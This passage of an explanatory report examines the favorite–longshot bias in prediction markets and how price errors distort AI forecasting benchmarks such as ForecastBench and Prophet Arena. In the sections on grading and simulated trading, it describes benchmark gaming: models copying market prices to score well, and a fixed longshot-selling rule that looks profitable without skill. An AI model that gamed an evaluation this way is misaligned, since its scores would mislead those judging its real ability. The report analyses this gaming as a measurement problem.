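| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

The bias is most consistent in politics and crypto, where longshots lost money and favorites made money under both weightings, and every interval excluded zero. Sports has more contracts than any other category and does not show the pattern, but the interval for its dollar-weighted longshot return, −75% to +111%, is too wide to tell us much.

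### Weather favorites in the final hours

The errors can also change as an event approaches. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studies 2,189 markets on the daily high temperature in ten cities, with 8.5 million trades between December 2025 and July 2026. Each market has several contracts for different temperature ranges, and exactly one contract pays off.

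Qiu and Qiu measured the bias in 1,585 markets from December to May, using the average prices that takers paid at various times before the day's temperature peak. Contracts below 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive 48 hours before the peak, but slightly too cheap between 9 and 3 hours before it. The error was much larger for contracts between 75 and 95 cents, which were about 10 points too expensive six hours before the peak.

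This is the reverse of the usual favorite–longshot bias, in which favorites are too cheap. It doesn't necessarily contradict Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who found a small gain on weather favorites. They counted only purchases at 90 cents or more, and combined purchases from all times before the outcome.

Qiu and Qiu tested the result on July markets by simulating purchases of No against these favorites during the last 12 hours before the peak. The simulated trades earned 50.7% after fees, even though only 20.7% of the No contracts won. But there were only 184 trades, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 103%. The simulation also used average trade prices and ignored the spread and the number of contracts on offer, so it does not show that anyone could have made this profit. Buying No against longshots 30 to 48 hours before the peak lost 0.2% after fees.

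Any correction that always moves extreme prices further toward 0 or 1 would have made the prices of these weather favorites less accurate.

### Wide spreads on longshots

All of these studies compare outcomes with trade prices. AI benchmarks may instead record the midpoint between the bid and ask, and how far that is from the trade price depends on the spread.

Dubach measured spreads in 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. The sample included the 100 markets with the most trading and 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades. The table shows the median spread for selected price ranges, both as a share of the midpoint and converted to cents at the middle of each range.

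| Midpoint | Markets | Spread as a share of midpoint | Spread in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 cents | 33 | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| 30–40 cents | 21 | 25.8% | 9.0 |
| 40–50 cents | 184 | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| 50–60 cents | 214 | 4.0% | 2.2 |
| 80–90 cents | 15 | 2.2% | 1.9 |
| Above 90 cents | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Spreads on contracts priced below 10 cents are wide relative to the price but narrow in cents. Dubach describes them as wider than those on favorites, but much of that difference comes from dividing by a lower price. If a Yes contract trades at 5 cents with a 0.9-cent spread, the matching No contract trades at 95 cents with the same spread, which is 18% of the Yes price and about 1% of the No price. The samples are also small, and the widest median spread in the table is for contracts between 30 and 40 cents, which is hard to attribute to a longshot effect.

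If the true probability lies between the bid and the ask, the midpoint can't be wrong by more than half the spread. For a 5-cent contract with a 0.9-cent spread, that is 0.45 percentage points. A taker who buys at the ask pays about 5.45 cents and loses about 8% on average if the midpoint is right. Trade prices can therefore show a longshot bias even when midpoints have none, if takers buy longshots more often than they sell them. On Kalshi, takers made 56.5% of the purchases at 10 cents or less.

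This explanation accounts for only part of the Polymarket losses. With contracts weighted equally, longshot buyers who accepted an existing offer lost 31.2%, while those who posted their own bids lost 3.5%. The spread could explain much of that gap. But weighted by dollars, the losses were much closer, at 22.2% and 17.6%.

### What could cause the bias

Racetrack bettors overpaid for longshots long before any exchange paid traders to post orders. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a 1949 study of horse racing. The bias can therefore arise without subsidies, though subsidies could still increase or reduce it. The table compares subsidies with the other main explanations.

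| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for long odds | Some people keep buying longshots despite their losses | Habitual buyers exist, but lose about as much per dollar as others |
| Misjudged probabilities | Makers and takers both overpay for longshots | Fits Kalshi; absent from Polymarket sports |
| Fees | Little or no bias in markets without fees | Longshots still lose in markets without fees |
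| Ticks | Losses concentrated at the lowest prices | Polymarket losses remain without purchases at 2 cents or less |
| Tied-up capital | Small losses when payout is near or sellers need less cash | Losses remain in both cases |
| Paid quoting | Prices shift when rewards start or stop | No direct test |

**Taste for long odds.** Some people may enjoy a small chance of a large win and accept a loss on average. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts that had most tended to buy longshots over the previous six months, after adjusting for how much and what they traded. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, while other accounts lost 20.3% on theirs. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence against a distinct group with unusual preferences sustaining the bias. The evidence is weak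 because everyone who buys the same contract at the same price gets the same return, no matter who pushed the price up.

**Misjudged probabilities.** If people generally overestimate small chances, the bias should appear in most subjects, which is hard to reconcile with its absence from sports on Polymarket. The size of the error also differs between exchanges. In the Kalshi model, the average belief about a 2% event is more than 4 points too high, while Polymarket's longshot prices are off by a fraction of a point on average. Well-informed traders may correct more of the error on Polymarket, or the Kalshi estimate may include effects of the tick.

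Fees are too small to explain the losses on longshots. Polymarket charged no taker fees before January 2026, and in markets without fees, longshots still lost 5.2% by contract and 20.8% by dollar, although the second figure's interval includes zero. In a worked example for politics markets, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) calculates that a 4% fee rate, applied to p × (1 − p), adds about 0.04 cents to the cost of a 1-cent contract. On Kalshi, the taker fee during the sample period was about 0.33 cents on a 5-cent contract, or 7% of the price, while takers and makers together lost over 60% on contracts at 10 cents or less.

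**Ticks.** A one-cent tick can make a nearly worthless contract far too expensive, but it distorts prices of 5 or 8 cents much less. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe dropped purchases at 2 cents or less, the dollar-weighted loss grew from 19.3% to 23.7%, and its interval no longer included zero. The tick therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss on Polymarket. It could matter more on Kalshi, where all prices in the sample were whole cents.

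Interest lost on tied-up capital matters little when a contract pays out within a day, yet longshots bought no more than a day before the scheduled close still lost 10.9% by dollar and 13.1% by contract. On Kalshi, the bias was about as strong on the closing day as ten days earlier. In weather markets, favorites were too expensive hours before the temperature peak, whereas lost interest would make them too cheap.

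Interest may still matter for longer markets. Bürgi and colleagues cite Page and Clemen's 2013 study of the InTrade exchange, which found this bias in contracts far from closing but no significant error in contracts near closing.

For some events in which only one outcome can happen, Polymarket also lets traders share collateral across contracts. In a three-candidate election, $1 can then back one Yes contract for each candidate, instead of the $3 needed to create them separately. This makes it cheaper to sell overpriced longshots, so losses should be smaller. Losses were instead larger with shared collateral, at 7.8% by contract and 25.8% by dollar, compared with 5.9% and 9.8% without it. The intervals overlap and the events differ in other ways, so this does not show that sharing collateral worsens the bias. It does suggest that a shortage of cash is not the whole explanation.

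### The case for and against paid quoting

The evidence against the other causes does not count against liquidity rewards, because none of the comparisons above separates rewarded markets from unrewarded ones. A market that has no fees or that shares collateral can still pay rewards.

Makers' losses from buying longshots are consistent with subsidized quoting, since a maker might knowingly bid too much if the reward covers the expected loss. The return calculations exclude that reward. In the Polymarket data, makers bought $167.7 million of longshots and would have lost about $29 million if they had held them to the outcome. Singh's thesis put total liquidity rewards, for orders at all prices, at $9.3 million between November 2023 and July 2025. That could cover only part of the losses, but the comparison is rough because the periods don't match and makers often sell before the outcome.

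Another possibility is that longshot makers lose because better-informed traders sell to them before they can update their bids. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe checked for this by following $64.6 million of longshot purchases by makers. Trade prices were 4.9% above the purchase price after five minutes, 7.0% after an hour, and 6.6% after a day, but the purchases had lost 36.3% once the outcomes were known. Since later traders paid even more than the makers had, this pattern fits a widely shared overvaluation better than outdated bids. However, some of those later trades may have taken place at the ask, a price the makers could not have obtained by selling immediately.

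Maker rebates are an unlikely cause of most of the Polymarket bias, because the exchange had no taker fees to fund them before 2026. Makers also do not seem to need rebates to stay in business. According to *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), makers in Polymarket's five-minute markets earned a profit without them, and the contracts they held won 56.8% of the time.

Kalshi's volume program can't have caused the bias that Bürgi and colleagues measured, because its listed start date was five months after their data ended. The weekly rebates of early 2024 excluded prices near 0 and 1.

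Bergring (2025) interprets the bias differently in *Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University. After reviewing earlier research, Bergring argues that ticks and fees create a premium that compensates makers for their risk, and that nobody would keep offering longshots unless they were somewhat too expensive. If so, a liquidity reward could replace part of the premium and make prices more accurate.

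The argument works for makers who sell longshots, since they benefit from the high price, but it does not explain why makers who buy longshots also lose. A maker who wants compensation for risk should bid below the contract's value and ask above it. Bürgi and colleagues could not reproduce the Kalshi results without assuming biased beliefs, even though their model included taker fees and allowed makers to charge for the risk that nobody accepts their orders.

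On present evidence, misjudged probabilities are the best single explanation for the error in Kalshi prices near 0 and 1, but no single cause explains the error across all Polymarket markets. Liquidity rewards may increase the error in some markets and reduce it in others. Researchers have not shown that these rewards cause a substantial share of it.

### One market before and after a reward

A Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ will return before 2027 provides the closest look at what happens when a reward begins. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, a case study by the data vendor Telonex, reports that a sponsor added about $70,000 in liquidity rewards on February 17, 2026, when Yes was trading at around 3 to 4 cents.

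Within minutes, makers had posted far more orders. The number of contracts at the best prices rose to 23.5 times its earlier level, and the number across the 25 best price levels rose to 15 times. The number of active makers rose from 302 on February 16 to 639 on February 18. The median spread stayed at about 0.1 cents because it was already as narrow as the tick size allowed.

Pushing the price up by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive, and pushing it down by a cent 12.7 times. This makes manipulation harder, as Telonex points out, but it also makes an inaccurate price harder to correct. If the true probability was close to zero, nearly the whole price was an error.

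The reward did not create that error, since the price was already well above zero. Interest can explain it. On February 17, the contract had 317 days left. At 4% annual interest, a seller betting against an impossible event over that period breaks even at 3.4 cents, unless the exchange also pays a holding reward.

Telonex measured order book depth and trading costs, but not whether the price became more accurate. With only one market, even the final outcome would be weak evidence of whether accuracy improved. The case does show that market makers respond to a reward quickly enough for researchers to measure its effect within hours.

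### How to test the effect of rewards

No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of prices in the same markets with and without liquidity rewards. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes a way to do this. Researchers would record separately when a market gets a designated market maker, when it becomes eligible for rewards, and when automated trading increases, because these changes can coincide. They would then compare markets that start receiving rewards at different times, and repeat the analysis with false start dates to check that the method does not find effects where none exist. Dalen has tried the method only on 320 simulated markets.

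Qin and Yang used a similar approach to study Polymarket's taker fees, which were phased in by category between January and March 2026. They estimated that the fees widened spreads by about 0.8 cents, but warned that some of their results looked implausibly precise, probably because they had underestimated the uncertainty. They did not test whether the fees affected the accuracy of prices.

Polymarket's temporary crypto rewards in August 2026 offer a chance to do that for liquidity rewards. Polymarket set aside up to $550,000 for five-minute markets, $350,000 for 15-minute markets and $100,000 for four-hour markets. It introduced the rewards while it was changing these markets to settle on an average crypto price over time instead of a single price, so comparing July with August would mix the effects of the two changes. Comparing August with September, after the rewards ended, is more useful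 as long as the settlement rule stayed the same in September.

The comparison could work as follows:

1. Record the midpoint at a fixed time before each market closes, such as one minute, in the last weeks of August and the first weeks of September. Save the spread, the waiting orders and any remaining reward settings as well.
2. Group the contracts by midpoint, and compare each group's average midpoint with the share that paid off. Keep contracts below 10 cents and above 90 cents separate from the rest.
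3. Measure how the error changed after the August rewards ended.
4. Subtract the change over the same weeks in crypto markets of other lengths whose rewards stayed the same. This removes effects that all crypto markets shared, such as a calmer September.

The test would need roughly 18,000 contracts in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-percentage-point change in the error on contracts worth about 3 cents, even if the outcomes were independent. One cryptocurrency has at most 8,928 five-minute markets in August, and only some of them would be near 0 or 1 a minute before closing. Markets on other cryptocurrencies would add less information than independent markets would, because cryptocurrency prices tend to move together. Researchers could reduce the noise by also comparing each midpoint with a probability calculated from the cryptocurrency's current price, its volatility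 and the time left.

Polymarket requires makers to quote both sides to earn rewards when the midpoint is below 10 cents, which allows a second test. The true probabilities of contracts at 9.5 and 10.5 cents should differ by only about a point. If the pricing error jumps at 10 cents in rewarded markets but not in others, the rule is a likely cause. Makers might push the midpoint above 10 cents to qualify, so researchers should check whether unusually many midpoints sit just above that threshold. A jump in the error at 10 cents would also be weak evidence about contracts at 1 cent.

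Neither test would show what happens in markets that last for months, where tied-up capital makes errors harder to correct. Sponsored rewards could help researchers study these markets because they begin on different dates in many of them. A new reward usually carries no information about the event, so researchers can estimate its effect from how midpoints tend to move in the hours after it begins, without waiting for outcomes. Sponsors may choose markets that are already in the news, which would make it hard to separate the reward's effect from the effect of the news. An exchange could avoid this by randomly choosing which long-running markets receive a reward.

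## Grading forecasters against market prices

A price that is 2 points too high affects a forecaster's score the same way whether the cause is a subsidy, a coarse tick or traders' misjudgment. The error can reverse the ranking of two forecasters if they are scored against the price instead of the outcome, but it often cancels out if the price is only a baseline.

### When the price replaces the outcome

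Suppose an event has a true probability π of 1%, and its contract trades at a price q of 3 cents. One forecaster knows the true probability and answers 1%. Another copies the price and answers 3%.

If the benchmark grades on outcomes, the expected log score of a forecast f is

−π × ln(f) − (1 − π) × ln(1 − f).

This is lowest when f equals π. The perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.056 and the copier's is 0.065, so the perfect forecaster wins by 0.009 on average. If the benchmark grades on the price instead, q replaces π:

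−q × ln(f) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − f).

Now the best score goes to whoever answers q. The copier gets 0.135 and the perfect forecaster 0.148, so the copier wins by 0.013.

Price labels also produce the wrong ranking much sooner than outcomes produce the right one. The copier has the same lead on every question like this when graded against prices, so one question is enough to put it ahead. With outcomes, the perfect forecaster gains 0.02 on the copier each time the event doesn't happen and loses 1.10 each time it does. An evaluation would need roughly 1,100 independent questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the perfect forecaster.

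The Brier score has the same problem on a smaller scale. When forecasts are scored by squared distance from the price, the copier gets 0 and the perfect forecaster gets 0.0004. When they are scored against outcomes, the expected scores are 0.0103 for the copier and 0.0099 for the perfect forecaster, so the perfect forecaster does better by 0.0004. The table shows these gaps for prices that are all 2 points too high.

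| True probability | Price | Copier's lead on price labels (log) | Perfect forecaster's lead on outcomes (log) | Either lead (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52¢ | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 12¢ | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 3¢ | 0.0132 | 0.0092 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 2.1¢ | 0.0441 | 0.0172 | 0.0004 |

Price labels can still rank forecasters correctly under some conditions. The squared distance between a forecast and the price is

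(f − q)² = (f − π)² − 2(f − π)(q − π) + (q − π)².

The first term on the right is the forecaster's true error, which the benchmark should measure. The last term is the same for every forecaster. The middle term improves the score of a forecaster whose error is in the same direction as the price's. If price errors average zero and are unrelated to forecasters' errors, the middle term averages zero and the ranking is correct.

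The middle term never averages out for a forecaster who copies the price, because the forecaster's errors are the price's errors. It also doesn't average out when the market repeats an error, such as overpricing longshots. Every forecaster who overestimates longshots then benefits, including one who has never seen a price. If the true probability is 1% and the price is 3 cents, a forecast of 4% scores better than a forecast of 1%.

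Price labels work well when forecasters differ a lot. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters answer 60% and 70%. Grading them against a price of either 45 or 55 cents ranks them correctly on a single question. Grading them against outcomes would require almost 90 such questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

### When errors near 0 and 1 matter

On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within 5 cents of 0 or 1, according to Dominus. If all of those prices were 2 points off and all the others were exactly right, a forecaster who knew every true probability would beat the market's average Brier score by only 0.0002. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, beat the market on ForecastBench by 0.0173, almost 90 times as much.

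Small errors near 0 and 1 barely affect an average Brier score. Errors in the middle of the range can be larger, and the Brier score squares them. Weighting Polymarket contracts equally gave errors of about 7 points at some mid-range prices. A 7-point error adds 0.0049 to a question's score, about as much as 12 questions with 2-point errors add together.

Errors near 0 and 1 can dominate the log score. If half of a benchmark's questions were about events with a 1% chance, priced at 3 cents, a forecaster who corrected those prices and copied the rest would improve the average log score by 0.0046. Errors near 0 and 1 also matter when a benchmark converts forecasts into bets, because a dollar buys many contracts at low prices.

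### ForecastBench's provisional scores

ForecastBench originally graded forecasts on open questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues justified this rule by noting that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as resolution approaches. The rule also let them score every market question, resolved or not.

Because the label changed every night, forecasters were in effect predicting where the price would go. In the earlier example, an event with a 1% chance trades at 2.9 cents a year before payout because sellers give up interest. A correct forecast of 1% initially scores worse than a forecast of 2.9% copied from the price. A month before payout, the price has fallen to about 1.2 cents and the correct forecast scores better. Provisional scores were therefore least reliable on distant questions, which also kept their provisional scores the longest.

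Mixing provisional and final scores causes another problem. A forecast of 50% on a 50-cent contract has a provisional score of 0, but its final score is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Average scores would tend to get worse as questions resolved, even if every forecast was as good as possible.

In the first published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on 76 market forecasts when its prompt included the crowd forecast and 0.133 when it didn't, with the same reasoning instructions (lower is better). Part of the improvement may have come from grading the model against a later value of the same crowd forecast.

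Under ForecastBench's original rules, if a model skipped a market question, the benchmark filled in the crowd forecast from the due date, so the model got the same score as one that had copied that forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to people who collected prices from the market sites. They also found that the top models answered every question. By August 2026, the benchmark filled in 50% for skipped questions and required models to answer 95% of the questions.

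ForecastBench appears to have stopped using prices as provisional grades between April and October 2025. Karger and colleagues still described the practice in slides for a conference in late April. In October, Bastani and colleagues announced the ranking method based on the market's Brier score, which can be calculated only after a question resolves. They did not mention the end of provisional scores, so the exact date is unclear.

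### The market as a baseline

ForecastBench now has two main leaderboards. The tournament board allows search tools and other aids, while the baseline board tests models without them. On the tournament board, the adjusted score for a market question is

forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score,

using the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The baseline board instead estimates a question's difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on it. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the market is the appropriate comparison for tournament entries because they can use tools, and that it plans to retire the baseline board.

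Subtracting the market's score can't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, even if the market price is faulty, because it subtracts the same number from each forecaster's score. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.10 stays ahead of one with 0.12, whether the market scored 0.05 or 0.15. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports identical rankings with and without the subtraction on 25 ForecastBench rounds.

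The order can change when forecasters answer different questions:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Nearly settled | Contested |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted score | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Forecaster A has the better raw score, but only because A's questions were easier. After the adjustment, B is ahead.

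An inaccurate price makes a question look harder than it is, because the market's expected Brier score is π(1 − π) + (q − π)². Suppose two forecasters both know every true probability. One answers questions from markets with accurate prices and gets an average adjusted score of 0. The other answers questions from neglected markets, where prices are 7 points off, and gets −0.0049. Although the two are equally skilled, their scores differ by more than a quarter of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

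Subsidies could affect comparisons between people and AI systems because the two made their forecasts at different times. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI entries come from 33 rounds between 2024 and 2026. If subsidies made prices more accurate over that period, recent AI systems have had a tougher baseline to beat than the superforecasters did, or an easier one if prices became less accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how subsidies changed the accuracy of prices over that period.

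Dominus also tested whether beating the market is easier on some questions than others. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 higher, so forecasters did better relative to the market on harder questions. Correcting for the mix of questions barely changed the superforecasters' adjusted score, which went from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The published scores need another conversion. ForecastBench adds a constant to the adjusted score and converts the result to the Brier Index, defined by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, as

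(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The constant is the market's average Brier score on resolved questions, so it changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, it rose by 36.9%, which lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions from 80.3% to 75.6%, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

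Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the index as a proper score but withdrew the claim in March 2026. With only one question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The problem is much smaller with hundreds of questions, because the square root applies to the average and any one forecast barely changes that average.

Benchmarks can grade forecasters without using market prices. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and compared them with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models beat this baseline by 0.024 to 0.033 in Brier score. Price errors can't affect that result, but it also doesn't show whether the models forecast better than the market.

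### What copying the price earns

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* lists benchmark gaming as one reason good benchmark results may not reflect forecasting ability. Copying prices is a simple example, and a model can do it without anyone intending to game the benchmark.

GPT-4.5 led ForecastBench's market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models. The 0.994 correlation between its answers and the prices in its prompts is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, a forecaster whose answers typically differ from them by 4 points also has a correlation of about 0.994. Bastani and colleagues had more direct evidence in the answers that matched the prices exactly and in the median difference of half a point.

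Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would do by copying every price, and called the result the "copier line". As of August 11, 2026, the figures on the tournament board were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Best entry from Cassi, an AI forecasting company | 76.6 |

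ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without prices in their prompts. The median run scored 51.5 without prices, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with them. Even with prices, the models did worse than they would have by repeating them.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus's headline describes them as losing to the price they "were shown", but the adjusted score uses the newer due-date price. That price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price in the prompt, so a forecaster that exactly copied the prompt price would have an expected adjusted score of about +0.0076 and could be among the 442. On the leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored at or below the line for the due-date price, but only 204 did so for the prompt price.

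Without a correction for the number of tests, only Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market, with adjusted scores of −0.0220 and −0.0173. Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' result is based on 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so their true lead over the market could be tiny.

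Dominus also cautions that a forecast's closeness to the market price does not show how the forecaster reached it. An outside system might have used the price in the prompt, found a newer one, or reached a similar number independently. On a contract trading at 1 cent, many forecasters would answer about 1% without looking at the price. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

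The experiment with and without prices covers only ForecastBench's own models, so it can't show how much outside systems depend on prices. The copier line assumes that a copier gets a representative mix of questions, and it has to be recalculated as more questions resolve.

### As AI approaches the market's accuracy

Price labels become less useful as forecasters improve. Suppose prices are typically 5 points off, and forecasters' errors are unrelated to the errors in prices. The table shows forecasters' average squared distance from the price and from the true probability. The latter is also the part of the outcome-based Brier score that a forecaster can control.

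| Forecaster | Distance from price | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Typically 20 points off | 0.0425 | 0.0400 |
| Typically 10 points off | 0.0125 | 0.0100 |
| Typically 5 points off | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Perfect | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Copies the price | 0 | 0.0025 |

Grading against market prices correctly ranks the forecaster who is 10 points off well above the one who is 20 points off, but it also ranks the one who copies the market price above the perfect forecaster. This error mattered less when every AI system was far less accurate than the market.

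In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, which is little evidence of a difference in accuracy. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

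The institute noted that many confidence intervals overlapped and that the human forecasts dated from 2024. It planned to collect new ones in the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison set AI systems that were improving against people who had forecast once, mostly alone and with little updating. It also criticized the institute for not examining whether the leading systems copied market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But its question about copying matters because a system that starts from the market price and makes small improvements could match the superforecasters without being able to forecast well where no market exists.

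Good Judgment pointed to a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. Explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s.

If a benchmark had used a market price of 92% as the label, the superforecasters' forecast of 100% would have had a squared error of 0.0064, and a forecaster who copied the price would have had zero. Under an uncapped log score, the superforecasters' penalty would have been infinite. The Fed did cut rates, so against the outcome the superforecasters had zero error and the copier had 0.0064. One correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was justified, but price labels would have penalized that forecast even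 if it was.

Metaculus scores teams of professional forecasters and AI bots on outcomes rather than market prices, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.26 points that summer.

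Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

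A system can match the market's accuracy without adding any information to the market price. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, tried to measure how much information forecasts add. It predicted outcomes from market prices alone, then from prices and a model's forecasts together, and checked how much the average log score improved. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, frontier models improved the score by only about 0.001, and this gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the one round with published human forecasts.

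These figures mostly describe standard models that ForecastBench ran itself. Outside systems with research tools did slightly better, though Vaticinus Research calls that result fragile. The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 market questions, so it is also uncertain.

An improvement of 0.001 is small enough for price errors near 0 and 1 to matter. A forecaster could beat the market's average log score by that much if it copied every price except on one question in nine, where it corrected a 3-cent price to the true probability of 1%. (Vaticinus Research's method might give less credit for this, because the method can learn a consistent bias from the prices alone.) Using the price as the label would penalize the forecaster for that correction.

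### Simulated trading profit

Some benchmarks also measure whether a forecaster could make money by trading against the market. Prophet Arena, introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), does this with events from Kalshi. Its first results covered 1,367 events with 72,136 yes/no contracts, and 76% of the events were in sports. Models receive news and current prices, then give a probability for each contract.

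The benchmark simulates a $1 bet on every contract. If p is the model's forecast and q is the price of Yes, it buys Yes when

p/q ≥ (1 − p)/(1 − q),

and otherwise buys No. This simplifies to buying Yes whenever the forecast is at least as high as the price. A return above $1 is a profit.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
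| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | $0.899 |

Grok-4 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 but a lower return. All four models lost money on average. The intervals around the returns are wide, about 4 cents either way for GPT-5 and 10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.

The market baseline's forecast equals the price, so the two sides of the betting rule are tied, and the rule breaks ties by buying Yes. Taken literally, this means the baseline buys every Yes contract, and its loss of about 10 cents per dollar measures how overpriced those contracts were. A model could beat the baseline just by buying No more often.

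#### Large payoffs at low prices

The ratio p/q, the expected return from buying Yes under a model's forecast, becomes very large when the price q is near 0. Every forecast in the table is 1 point above the price.

| Price | Forecast | p/q | Payout on $1 if Yes wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | 51% | 1.02 | $2 |
| 10¢ | 11% | 1.10 | $10 |
| 1¢ | 2% | 2.00 | $100 |
| 0.1¢ | 1.1% | 11.00 | $1,000 |

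A rounding error on a 1-cent contract can look like a chance to double one's money. Contracts this cheap also make returns noisy. Over 1,000 bets, one extra win at 1 cent adds 10 cents to the average return, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and the market baseline. Over 72,136 bets, about 32 extra wins at that price would equal the gap.

Because every bet is $1, the size of the gap between the forecast and the price doesn't affect the return. If a contract costs 5 cents, a forecaster buys No whether its forecast is 0% or 4.9%. If a model copies prices and rounds its answers, the rounding may decide the bet. At a price of 2.5 cents, the model buys No if it rounds down to 2% and Yes if it rounds up to 3%.

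#### Prices that nobody can trade at

Yang and colleagues assume that a trader can buy Yes at the market's implied probability q and No at 1 − q, but in a real order book the buyer has to pay the ask. Suppose a contract has a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 3 cents, and its true probability is 2.5%. In a simulation that uses the 2-cent midpoint, a $1 purchase of Yes returns $1.25 on average, a 25% profit. At the 3-cent ask, the same purchase returns 83 cents on average, a 17% loss before fees.

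Prophet Arena's market data consist of the last trade and the asking prices for Yes and No. In this example, the Yes ask is 3 cents and the No ask is 99 cents, so they add up to $1.02. Yang and colleagues attribute such excesses to transaction fees, but the spread alone is enough to cause them. Scaling the asks down to add up to $1 gives a Yes price of 2.9 cents, almost a cent above the midpoint. Yang and colleagues say they normalize contract prices but don't give the exact calculation, so it is unclear how much this affects their results.

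A subsidy can also create a simulated profit that is hard to earn in practice. In the earlier example, where a contract worth 0.3 cents has a midpoint of 1.5 cents, buying No at 98.5 cents earns a simulated 1.2%. A real trader pays 99 cents and earns 0.7%, before fees.

#### Selling every longshot

If longshots are consistently too expensive, a fixed rule can make money without any knowledge of the events. A 5-cent contract is worth about 3.4 cents according to the fitted line for Kalshi described earlier. Buying Yes at 5 cents therefore returns 68 cents per dollar, while buying No at 95 cents returns about $1.02. A program that answers 0% for every 5-cent contract would make a simulated profit and far outperform the market baseline, which returns 68 cents per dollar.

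The same program would be less accurate than the market, because its forecast is 3.4 points from the true probability and the price is 1.6 points away. The Brier score would correctly rank the forecast below the price.

Prophet Arena's averages could make this rule look even better. Yang and colleagues weight each event equally when they average Brier scores, so that events with many contracts don't dominate. But they define the average return across contracts, which gives more weight to events with many unlikely outcomes. Events have about 53 contracts on average.

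Selling longshots can look skillful even when prices are right. Someone who buys No at 95 cents gains 5.3% on each bet until a longshot wins. If each longshot has a 5% chance of winning and the bets are independent, there is about a 50% chance that the first 13 bets all make money.

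## Training forecasters on market prices

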